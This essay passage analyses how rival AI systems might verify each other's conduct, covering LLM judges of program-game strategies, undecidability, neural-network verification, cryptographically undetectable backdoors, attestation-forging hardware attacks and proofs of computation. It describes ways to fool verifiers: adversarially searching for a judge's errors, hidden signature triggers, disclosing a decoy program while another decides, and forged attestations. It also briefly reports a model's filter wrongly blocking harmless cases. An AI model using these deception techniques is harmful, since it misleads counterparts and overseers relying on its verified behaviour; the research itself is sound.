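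Claude Opus 4.6 made the original decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 and Claude Fable 5 with 78, and the two agreed with each other on 76. All the disagreements were about strategies that evaluate how others treat third parties. Rewording a strategy should matter little to a model making these decisions, though it would stop CliqueBot from recognising the strategy.

When Mirror meets its copy, its rule doesn't settle the outcome, because it allows both programs to share or both to take. The language model acting as judge chose sharing. Glass attributes this to the judge's disposition rather than to the strategy, and another judge could have chosen differently. Two FairBots avoid this ambiguity because of Löb's theorem.

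### Why judgement is weaker than proof

Informal judgement has an advantage over proof. Bounded FairBot defects against a willing cooperator if the cooperator's code is too tangled for a short proof, while a language model may still understand what the code does. CliqueBot is brittle in another way, because it doesn't cooperate with a program that behaves as it does but has a different text. Glass treats all cooperation by proof as brittle in this way, but two FairBots can cooperate even if their designers wrote them in different languages.

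The accuracy a player needs depends on the stakes. A judge that is right 88 per cent of the time could be very useful with the standard payoffs, but it would be far too unreliable if a player lost 1,000 by cooperating alone. The models in the 2025 experiments are no longer the strongest, and newer ones would probably score higher on the same strategies.

But the judge's main weakness is that an opponent can search for its mistakes, and a higher average score would not change that. The 239 strategies came from a research library, and nobody had written them to mislead a language model. A hostile player with access to the same model could privately test thousands of versions of a defecting program and submit one that the model misclassifies as cooperative. The model's accuracy on ordinary code would be a poor guide to this risk. The same search would fail against a sound proof system, because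 no program that defects has a proof that it cooperates.

Judgement also leaves room for dispute. Glass used one model at a time to judge for everyone, but two suspicious parties might each insist on using its own model. Models can also fail for unrelated reasons. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter wrongly blocked eight of Glass's harmless cases, so another model had to decide them.

A language model can also help without anyone having to trust its judgement. It can propose a proof about the other program, which a proof checker then accepts or rejects. AI agents wrote most of the Lean formalization this way. The model's mistakes can waste time, but they can't make a defector pass as a cooperator. This method works only if the model can find a proof of the other program's relevant behaviour.

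## Whether the behaviour of a real AI system can be proved

A proof checker can accept a proof about another program from any source, but the proof has to exist and somebody has to find it. FairBot and similar programs are a few lines long, and their designers wrote them with proofs in mind. An AI system that manages a data centre is far larger, and nobody designed it for this purpose. A famous theorem in computer science also seems to rule out such proofs.

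### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop, a task known as the halting problem. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. "Lends capacity whenever asked" is such a property, so no program can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it.

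Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the argument to AI systems. Suppose somebody had written a perfect verifier. One could then write a program, here called Contrary, that works as follows:

1. Contrary produces a copy of its own text. (CliqueBot relies on a similar trick.)
2. It runs the verifier on that text.
3. If the verifier answers that Contrary always lends, Contrary refuses every request. Otherwise it grants every request.

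The verifier's answer is wrong either way, so no perfect verifier exists.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. It is still possible to prove things about a particular program, and it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to lend will lend. The theorem also allows a verifier that sometimes answers "don't know", provided its definite answers are always right. FairBot works this way, since it defects whenever it finds no proof. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts whose properties they have already proved, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards.

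*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) takes a more pessimistic view of the same theorem. It adds that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some systems are safe but can't be proved safe from a given set of axioms. This is true, but two parties who want to cooperate each need only one system that does its job and comes with a proof, not a way to recognise every trustworthy system.

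Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle one could check every case. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, not logical impossibility, since a network that takes 1,000 bits of input has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, but an AI agent runs its network repeatedly until some condition holds, which might never happen. A proof about one run of the network is therefore not a proof about the agent. They suggest adding a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps.

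### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University developed proof-carrying code for computers that have to run programs from strangers. It works like this:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, such as "the program reads only the memory assigned to it".
2. The supplier sends a program together with a proof that the program obeys the policy.
3. The host works out from the program's text exactly what the proof has to establish, and checks that it does.
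4. The host runs the program only if the check succeeds.

The host doesn't have to trust the supplier or understand how the program works. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the proof is no longer valid for it, or the proof is still valid and the altered program also obeys the policy.

Two AI systems could exchange programs and proofs in the same way. Each would then have to find the proof about its own program, which it knows best and can rewrite wherever things are hard to prove. Rice's theorem is only a small obstacle here, because the owner of a program like Contrary has no proof to send and so gets no cooperation. But an honest system that can't prove its honesty gets none either, so the arrangement is useful only if cooperative AI systems can produce such proofs.

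### What verification establishes about a neural network

The main objection, which Marcellino raised in a short LessWrong post, is that the "source code" of a superintelligence is likely to be a neural network, and that it is far from clear anyone could prove things about one in a reasonable time. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights set in training, adds the results and applies a fixed function, so no line of the program corresponds to the decision to lend.

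Researchers can still prove some facts about such networks. A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that its outputs should then meet. The usual example is trying to prove that no small change to the pixels of a given photograph changes an image classifier's answer. A successful proof covers every change up to a set size, but it doesn't cover any other photograph.

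Most verifiers calculate bounds. They start with the range of each input and work out, layer by layer, a range that each unit's output must lie in. These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose an input between 0 and 1 goes to two units that both pass it on unchanged, and the network outputs the difference between them. The output is always 0, but a method that bounds each unit separately finds only that it lies between −1 and 1. Better methods keep track of some of the relationships between units. When the bounds are still too wide, the verifier splits the problem into cases. The most common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the verifier can treat these two cases separately and get tighter bounds in each. With 300 such units there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete,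 so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The table shows how many problems the overall winner settled by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

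| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct output over ranges of five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Certificate valid in every state of the system | 12 of 12 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after tiny changes to all pixels | 123 of 200 |
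| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable | Not given | Same answer after small changes to all pixels | 38 of 60 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The transformers, which use the same basic design as today's language models, have less than a thousandth of the large classifier's parameters, yet the winning tool failed on more than a third of the transformer problems. The tool's developers had proposed these problems and removed the easiest ones beforehand. Kaulen chose the problems in the last row from a set of 60,000, of which the winning tool had left 2,994 unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

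A bargain would need a property that holds in every situation the system could meet, similar to the second row. In those problems a situation consists of only two to six numbers.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The developers who proposed these problems had filtered out most cases with counterexamples, so a false claim would be hard to detect on them. On other problems, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or unsupported. A rival AI system would have no reason to accept such a verdict. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can check, as in proof-carrying code.

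Many verifiers also assume that the network calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round, and the result can depend on the software and the order of the operations. This rarely matters for an ordinary network. However, a party that chose its own weights could look for a network that complies with the agreement in exact arithmetic and violates it after rounding.

### Language models

Proofs about language models are much further behind. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that running a model on sample inputs can't prove a claim about every input, because in the worst case one has to try them all. GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, so there are about 10⁴⁷ different inputs of ten words or fragments.

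Reading the weights doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether an idealised transformer accepts any input at all. If "accept" stands for "break the agreement", this is what the other party wants to know. They proved the problem EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it far harder than NP-complete problems are thought to be. It is this hard because a small transformer can count up to enormous numbers, so the shortest input it accepts may be doubly exponentially long, growing roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ with the transformer's size n. The theorem shows that no method will be fast for every idealised transformer. It doesn't show that any particular real system is hard to verify, because real systems limit the length of their input and could never read one this long.

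Verifiers do not yet scale to the whole of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied them one layer at a time. Some properties one might hope to prove are also false. In their tests, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of cases.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all 124 million parameters of GPT-2. For 20 of 50 samples, it certifies that tiny changes to the numbers encoding the input don't change the predicted next word. But the method relies on a safety factor that the researchers raised from 1.5 to 2 to eliminate false certificates, so the result isn't a strict proof. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), progress in calculating bounds suggests that verifying individual properties will become feasible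 even for models with billions of parameters. Nobody appears to have proved anything like "this model keeps its agreements" for a language model of any size.

### Compact proofs

Someone who understands how a network works might be able to rule out millions of cases with one argument, while a verifier without that knowledge has to consider every case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 very small transformers, each with a single layer, that had learned to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

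The researchers worked out how the networks do this. Each network gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for every increase of one, and then copies the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers turned this explanation into programs that use a network's weights to calculate a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The more of the explanation a proof uses, the fewer cases it has to check.

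| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation of the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The guarantee is weaker because the explanation isn't perfect. Each network also contains small irregularities that don't seem to serve any purpose, and the proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way possible. In practice they mostly cancel out, but nobody has a short proof that they do. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks, where such errors would build up over many layers.

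Average accuracy is also the wrong thing to guarantee in a bargain with a rival, because a party that wanted to defect would need only one input on which the network is wrong. A network with 95.3 per cent accuracy could be wrong on nearly 790,000 inputs.

Researchers have started to automate some of the work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) notes that people previously had to write each compact proof by hand for a particular model and task, and outlines how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes algorithms that extract a smaller part of a vision network and prove that it agrees with the whole network across a range of inputs. One could then try to prove further properties of the smaller part.

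Another approach produces estimates instead of proofs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate a simple network's average output from its structure, with less computation than testing the network on random inputs. So far the method works for wide, untrained networks. An agent that relied on such an estimate would be predicting the other party's behaviour.

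### Hidden triggers

A network's builder may want it to fail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application, for example by changing the last few digits of the loan amount. The bank can test the network on any number of ordinary applications without noticing the backdoor.

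Their first method works for any network and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The modified network behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, someone who can only run the network cannot feasibly find an input on which the two differ. An inspector who also read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

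The second method hides the backdoor from this inspector too. It works for two simple kinds of network whose training starts from random numbers. The builder follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but secretly replaces the random numbers with special ones that look random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient inspector can tell the resulting network from a clean one, even with all the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers, unless it can solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. They leave open whether the result extends to other popular training methods.

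Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit to such hiding. If an attacker can influence a network only through the labels on its training examples, the network has to learn the trigger from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. Kaneko confirmed this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This would help a developer whose training data an outsider had tampered with, but it wouldn't help against a rival AI system that had built its own network, because the rival could write the trigger directly into the weights.

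Two data centres therefore cannot rely on inspecting each other's networks. The first could send a network that lends on every request except those carrying its owner's signature, and the second would find nothing wrong with it.

An inspector that rejects every network without a proof is much harder to deceive than one that accepts every network in which it finds no fault. If a network has a hidden trigger, the statement "it lends on every request" is false, so a sound proof system can't prove it, however well the builder hid the trigger.

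But this doesn't give honest builders a proof. If there were an efficient way to find proofs that clean networks of these two kinds are clean, an inspector could use it to tell clean networks from tampered ones, which Goldwasser and colleagues have shown to be infeasible. An honest builder is no better off than the inspector, because it could tell the inspector everything it knows about the finished network. It therefore has to do something different during training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the other party could supply the random numbers, or that both could generate them together, and that the builder could then prove that it carried out the agreed procedure correctly. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and is much harder to arrange if the builder contributes its own expertise as well as computing power. The proof would also establish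 only that nobody tampered with the training, and an honestly trained network can still break agreements.

### Stating what the parties agreed

Even if a network permitted every kind of proof, someone would still have to state formally what to prove. Suppose the first data centre promises to lend its spare capacity in the evening. A checkable version might read "between 18:00 and 22:00, start within ten seconds any job that the other centre submits, up to a total of 1,000 processors". But no program can guarantee this, because the power might fail. If the agreement makes an exception for emergencies, the lender gains by declaring them, so the agreement also has to define an emergency and state how the program detects one. The lender could avoid this by promising only that its program will send the command to start the job. A proof can establish that from the code alone, but then the borrower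 bears the risk that the command has no effect.

Proving anything about a system's effects requires a mathematical model of the physical world. One problem in the 2026 competition involved a neural network that steers a small drone, and the winning tool settled all 80 questions about whether the drone stays stable. However, the drone in the problem was itself a small neural network that researchers had trained to imitate a drone's motion. The proofs apply to a real drone only as far as it behaves like the imitation.

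*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that developers accept this dependence and make it explicit. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as having three components: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The model only has to describe the effects that matter for the specification, and where those effects are uncertain, it should if possible cover more outcomes than could really happen. In the data-centre case, the guarantee might be that at most one request in 10,000 fails, given a stated model of the power supply.

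Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that such guarantees can make AI safe in general. People disagree about what they want from AI, and their wishes change, partly under the influence of AI itself. The right action can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In Großmann's example, a system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless until a new pathogen turns out to use a closely related one. Even for a fixed specification, the results on computational complexity make it unlikely that any general procedure could certify AI systems in open-ended use.

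Großmann accepts that narrow and well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and proponents of guaranteed safety accept that a proof is only as good as the model it is based on. They disagree mainly about how many useful tasks one can make narrow enough. An agreement between two AI systems is an easier case than safety in general, because the parties need a text that both accept rather than a formal definition of human values, and they can choose terms where compliance is easy to prove. Proof should work far better for agreements about computing, data or payments, which take effect inside computers, than for agreements about armies or factories.

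The objection about unknown facts still applies, and it is more serious between rivals. Each party chooses its program after reading the specification, so it can look for behaviour that meets the specification but defeats its purpose. A correct proof would not reveal this, since it shows only that the program meets the specification.

### What a superintelligence could change

AI systems are already useful for proving things about ordinary software. Verifying a program with a loop requires a statement that stays true every time the loop runs, and finding one used to take an expert. *ConVer* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model suggests such statements and a conventional verifier checks them. On 11 short but difficult test programs, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with seven, and two other models with six each. None of the three succeeded with the other four, which needed complicated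 statements about how several functions work together. These are not the strongest models available, and AI agents wrote most of the Lean formalization of program games, which is far larger than these test programs. Duclaux and colleagues add that a proof checker's results could serve as rewards for training better proof-writing systems, because it can check any number of attempts without human help.

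AI also helps to build the verifiers. Vibecheck came a close second in the 2026 competition, with no incorrect results to the winner's one. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the program from their instructions.

A superintelligence could probably find much longer and less obvious proofs than these, and might understand its own network well enough to write compact proofs about it. But it couldn't produce a sound proof of a false statement, or a short proof where only long ones exist. The results about worst cases and hidden triggers also apply to every efficient method, including any that no human has thought of. A superintelligent neural network produced by ordinary training might be unable to prove that it would behave well, even if it were entirely willing to cooperate.

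It could, however, build a different kind of system. One reader replied to Marcellino's objection by guessing that superintelligences may no longer be neural networks late in AI development. Levine encourages mathematicians to design networks and training methods that learn the same tasks in a more understandable way. The value of agreements would give AI systems their own reason to adopt such designs, but making a system provable can reduce its accuracy. In the 2026 competition, image classifiers trained to provably withstand small changes to an image classified about 84 per cent of images correctly. Those trained to withstand changes four times as large, on the same kind of images, classified less than 58 per cent correctly.

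An easier option is to leave the large network as it is and prove something about a small program between it and the outside world. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that checks each output of a network and replaces any that breaks a given rule with a harmless one, so the combined system always obeys the rule, whatever the network does. The filter has to recognise violations, which is much easier for a rule like "start this job" than for "say nothing harmful". Großmann cites work on settings in which filtering a language model's outputs is computationally intractable.

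Each data centre could use such a program as its negotiating agent. The program, short and written in ordinary code, would receive the other centre's requests and control the lending, while the large network managed everything else. A hidden trigger in the network would then make no difference to the agreement. The program could be a bounded FairBot that lends if it can prove that its counterpart lends, since the argument for mutual cooperation requires only facts about the two programs that make the decision.

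If the network itself had to decide, the parties could restrict what it receives. Suppose a request consists only of an hour of the day and a whole number between 1 and 1,000 for the amount. The parties could then run the network on all 24,000 possible requests and record the results. If the network has no memory and uses no random numbers, this record proves how it will respond to every such request, however large the network is. These requests are also too short to contain a secret signature, which takes hundreds of bits, because each carries fewer than 15.

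These arrangements limit what the parties can agree on. If the short program lends only "spare" capacity and the network reports how much is spare, the network can report that there is none. The agreement therefore has to fix an amount, or rely on a meter that the network can't influence. The network must also have no other way to stop the borrowed processors, which depends on the hardware as well as the code. A program simple enough to prove things about will also follow its terms in situations that nobody foresaw, such as continuing to lend processors that the other centre is using to attack the lender. The parties could let the network step in in such cases, but the lender's promise would again depend on how the network behaves.

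## Showing that the disclosed program is the one in control

A party can disclose a provably cooperative program and then let something else make the decision. Nisan Stiennon describes this trick in a comment included in *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay on how AI systems might combine mutual proof with cryptography. An AI writes a bounded FairBot, presents it as its own source code, waits for the other side to cooperate, and then defects. The other side's proofs about the bounded FairBot are correct, but that program did not control the AI's decision.

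Tennenholtz's program game rules this out because the computer that discloses the programs also runs them. Two data centres on separate sites have no such computer, and the first could mislead the second in several ways:

- False code: the program that handles requests differs from the one it disclosed.
- An undisclosed second system: the disclosed program really does lend the processors, but another program takes them back.
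- An override: the owner can cut the power, or change the settings that the program relies on.

To detect false code, the second centre needs evidence about which program is running. To detect a second system or an override, it needs evidence about everything else that could affect the processors, which is much harder to get. If an owner can use false code, a second system or an override without changing what the other side sees, the theorem about undetectable deviations applies, and disclosure adds nothing to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

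### Hardware attestation

Some processors can report which program they are running. This report, called an attestation, works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and vouches for the public key that matches it.
2. When a program starts in a protected part of the machine, the chip computes its fingerprint, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the program.
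3. The chip signs the fingerprint together with a random number that the other party has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The other party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the disclosed program.

The hardware also encrypts the program's memory and stops other software on the machine from changing it. Attestation therefore protects against false code and some overrides, though the owner can still switch the machine off. The other party has to trust that the chip's design is secure, that the manufacturer handles its keys properly, and that nobody has extracted the key from this particular chip.

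Attacks published in autumn 2025 showed that someone with physical access to the machine can steal the keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hobbyists could carry out with second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The researchers extracted signing keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted. Anyone with such a key can sign a report about any program, including one that runs without protection. The researchers also presented an attestation from Nvidia hardware in a different computer as their own. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical fingerprints and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

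Intel (2025) responded to two similar attacks by saying that this type of memory encryption was never meant to withstand physical tampering. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no fix. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, objects that such hardware is supposed to withstand physical access.

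Protection that fails against physical access is of little use between rival AI systems. Guards make it unlikely that an intruder will reach a cloud customer's machine, but an operator that wants to deceive a rival runs its own data centre and can work on the machine for as long as it likes. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped to develop one of the 2025 attacks, says that the attack leaves no trace.

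The problem has persisted. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a cheap device that takes minutes to install and can forge Intel attestations. In the same month, *Mior* (2026) described an attack on AMD's protected machines that requires only control of the software around them. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with an update, but the weakness in memory encryption remains until the hardware is replaced.

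A party can also be deceived without a forged report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research in which a client checks a genuine machine but ends up connected to a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

One response is to have somebody else guard the machine. *Physical integrity* separates custody, meaning who physically controls the hardware, from the isolation of a program and the attestation of its fingerprint. The chip's report doesn't cover custody. The paper's author, who works for a blockchain company that uses such hardware, compared the large cloud providers. Google's attestations for the machines in question carried no signature showing they came from a Google building, so the author could have produced an identical-looking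 one in a basement. Microsoft's do show that a machine is in its cloud, but outsiders can't confirm that the Microsoft software underneath matches the published source code. Amazon's system is the simplest to check, because customers have to trust Amazon for everything. Intel has published a scheme that would let any hosting company sign for the machines it controls, though the tools were not yet available.

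Using a custodian means that both centres must trust it instead of each other. Governments can secretly pressure such a company. In 2023, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell its customer. Moving the first centre's machine into the second centre's building wouldn't solve the problem either, because the second centre could then read or alter the program.

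The second centre could also do without the manufacturer's key by timing a program. It could send one that takes 10 seconds on a known type of chip and at least 20 seconds on any computer that only imitates the chip. If the right answer arrives after 10.5 seconds, the program probably ran on the real chip. This works only if the second centre knows how fast the other side's best hardware is, which would be hard to know about a superintelligence that designs its own chips.

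### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof of computation shows that a given program, run on a given input, produced a given output. The verifier doesn't have to trust the machine that ran the program. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, mentions one family of such proofs, called STARKs, which he helped to invent. In simplified form, they work like this:

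1. The prover runs the program and records every step.
2. It rewrites the record in a redundant form, in which a single wrong step causes errors in a large share of the whole.
3. It sends a fingerprint of the rewritten record, which commits it to that record.
4. The verifier picks a few places at random. The prover reveals what the record contains there, and the verifier checks that the pieces are consistent with each other and with the fingerprint.

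If each check catches a false record half the time, 40 independent checks will all miss it less than once in a trillion attempts. The verifier does little work even if the original calculation was very long.

Such a proof can also be zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals only that the statement is true. The first centre could publish only a fingerprint of its negotiating program, then prove that the program with this fingerprint produced today's answer. It could also prove that it has a valid formal proof that the hidden program will cooperate under the agreed conditions, since checking a formal proof is itself a calculation. *Proof of Collusion* proposes that each AI do this by writing a formal proof about its own conduct, which would probably be enormous, and turning it into a short certificate that keeps its code secret. The essay also suggests that one AI could retrain another in encrypted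 form to remove hidden triggers without learning how the other works, but its author admits that the arguments are not watertight.

FairBots have to prove things from each other's code. If the code is secret, they would have to accept the certified facts as extra axioms, so they would be only as safe as the cryptography behind the certificates.

Producing these proofs takes far more computation than running the program. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system zkLLM could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. That would be fast enough for two data centres that make one large decision a day, but much too slow for a system that answers requests every second, and many models are now far larger. The proofs would take much less computation if a short program made the decisions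 and the large network stayed outside the agreement.

A proof of computation doesn't show that anyone acts on the output. The first centre could run the honest program, prove that it returned "lend", and then let a second system refuse the loan. The second centre could insist on processors that execute only commands with a valid proof attached, but it would then have to verify that the processors work this way. Stiennon thinks an AI could prove which program is in control by combining protected hardware, machines that only start approved software, audits of chip factories and checkable proofs about chip designs. Most of these methods require somebody to inspect physical objects.

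### What AI could do to the cryptography

No prover, however intelligent, can prove a false statement in a sound proof system. Someone still has to check that the theorem is stated correctly, and this often takes human experts, according to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post about AI discoveries in cryptography.

A cryptographic proof is different, because convincing proofs of false statements can exist. The scheme above has far more possible records than fingerprints, so some records must share a fingerprint. A prover that could find suitable records with the same fingerprint might answer each check from whichever one passed it. Similarly, valid signatures on false attestations exist, and the system is secure only if nobody without the key can find them. Both methods therefore rely on the other side being unable to do certain computations, which is risky to assume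 about a superintelligence.

AI systems have already undermined some assumptions of this kind. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies didn't name the affected methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses don't affect newer cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies are moving their own systems to those standards.

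*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He advised people to assume that the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of public-key cryptography. This matters for attestation because one of the 2025 attacks extracted an Intel signing key that was an elliptic-curve key, according to OffSeq's *New WireTap Attack Extracts Intel SGX ECDSA Key via DDR4 Memory-Bus Interposer*. If Prince is right and the weaknesses turn out to be severe enough, a capable AI system could forge such attestations without physical access to the machine.

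Newer methods don't remove the doubt entirely. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that one of the company's models had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In November the company published a quantum attack on some structured lattices, the type of mathematical problem many of the new methods rely on. Ben-Sasson prefers cryptography based on fingerprints, as in STARKs, because it has less structure for an AI to exploit. He runs a company built on STARKs, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he recommends using several kinds of cryptography.

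Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, points out that the lattice attack would need astronomical computing resources to threaten systems in use today. Goldwasser, who also worked on undetectable backdoors and co-founded an encryption company, thinks that trust in a method should depend on whether it survives determined attempts to break it.

This rule is sensible when the people who test a method are about as capable as its likely attackers. Superintelligences would find it hard to know whether that condition held. A system that privately found a weakness would gain by keeping it secret, and its rival would see only that all the public attempts to break the method had failed. Each party could attack the proposed methods itself before relying on them, but it would still be exposed to a rival that was much better at cryptography.

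### A machine that both parties build

The parties could build a new machine together instead of verifying each other's existing ones. They would agree on its program, watch every stage of its construction, and then give it control of the resources the agreement covers. Neither party would need to understand the other's code, because the old systems would no longer control those resources.

In a simplified version of this idea, a construction service receives a program from each player and builds one machine for each different program. A player can then hand its resources to its machine, which makes all of that player's moves. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if both have handed their resources to the same machine, and otherwise defects. The service builds a single machine, and if both players hand it their resources, it cooperates for both and each earns 2. If the second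 player keeps its resources or submits a different program, the first player's machine defects and the second player earns at most 0. As with CliqueBot, the two texts have to match exactly, but players can ensure this by negotiating one text together.

Each party has to check the parts, the construction and the transfer. It can rely on its own inspectors, but they have to be able to find anything the other party's engineers can hide. Random selection makes their job easier. Suppose the two centres need one controller to run their shared processors. They could have 100 made, choose one at random and take the other 99 apart. If the inspectors can recognise tampering, someone who tampered with a single controller has a 1 per cent chance of getting it into use, and someone who tampered with two or more is certain to be caught. The parties must then guard the remaining controller together, since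 either might tamper with it later.

The transfer is another weak point, because the second centre could gain an advantage by refusing to hand over its processors after the first has done so. Handing them over in small instalments limits the possible loss. Watching the construction also wouldn't reveal hidden processors. A party that contributes 10,000 could have another 10,000 in a building it never mentioned. Finally, the joint machine would itself be powerful, and its makers would have to consider what it might become.

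### A neutral place for negotiating programs

A less drastic option is for each party to write a program that negotiates on its behalf and send it to a neutral environment. There the two programs can read each other's code, prove things about each other and reach an agreement. The environment releases only the result, for example that each centre will lend 400 processors between 18:00 and 22:00, and then erases both programs.

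The owners' own systems stay secret and don't need to be analysable, so an owner could be a huge neural network, a company or a person. Owners have a good reason to send a program that is easy to analyse, since a counterpart such as a bounded FairBot would otherwise defect.

The parties have to check that the environment runs the programs they sent and doesn't leak them. If it is a single computer, they must trust whoever operates it. They could instead use several operators, but *Physical integrity* points out that this improves accuracy and weakens secrecy. If five operators run the same negotiation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false verdict, but each of the five holds both programs and could leak them. Cryptography can split the data so that no operator sees all of it, though this slows the calculation and adds network traffic.

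Getting the parties to obey the verdict is harder. A dishonest owner could send a sincere negotiator that doesn't know the owner's plans. The negotiator would get the best terms it could, and its code would pass any inspection because the code contains no deception. The owner would then accept the other side's processors and lend none of its own.

To prevent this, the environment needs to control whatever the parties are bargaining about. Each centre could give the environment the only key to the processors it has offered, so that the verdict takes effect automatically. Each would then have to verify that the other's processors accept only that key. The neutral environment therefore works best if the parties have already solved the hardware problem, perhaps by building the controller together.

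### Faking and checking

Sceptics argue that superintelligences could never verify each other in these ways, because anyone can fake source code and an agent that is better at checking evidence will face rivals that are better at faking it. They expect suspicion to increase with intelligence, so that two sufficiently advanced agents are more likely to fight than to trust each other. Others reply that mistrust leaves both sides worse off, so each has a reason to make itself easy to verify and can design its programs and hardware for this from the start.

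The sceptics are right about evidence that is reliable only because a faker lacks some ability. This includes test results, source code files, cryptographic certificates, and attestations from a chip in the faker's own building. Their argument doesn't apply to formal proofs, and it is weaker against random inspection, because a cleverer cheat may hide its tampering better but still can't predict which of the 100 controllers will go into use.

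The 2025 attacks give some support to the idea of building verification in, because Chuang and colleagues partly blame a design choice. Intel gave its server chips weaker memory encryption than its earlier chips for personal computers so that protected memory could grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Engineers who expected a hostile owner could have chosen differently, though Chuang and colleagues say combining strong encryption with that much memory needs more research.

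Intel says it can't change the encryption in chips that already exist. This kind of verification therefore has to begin before anyone makes the hardware, with both parties, or somebody they both trust, watching the factory. Two superintelligences that each built their hardware alone might have to build new machines together before they could rely on any proof.

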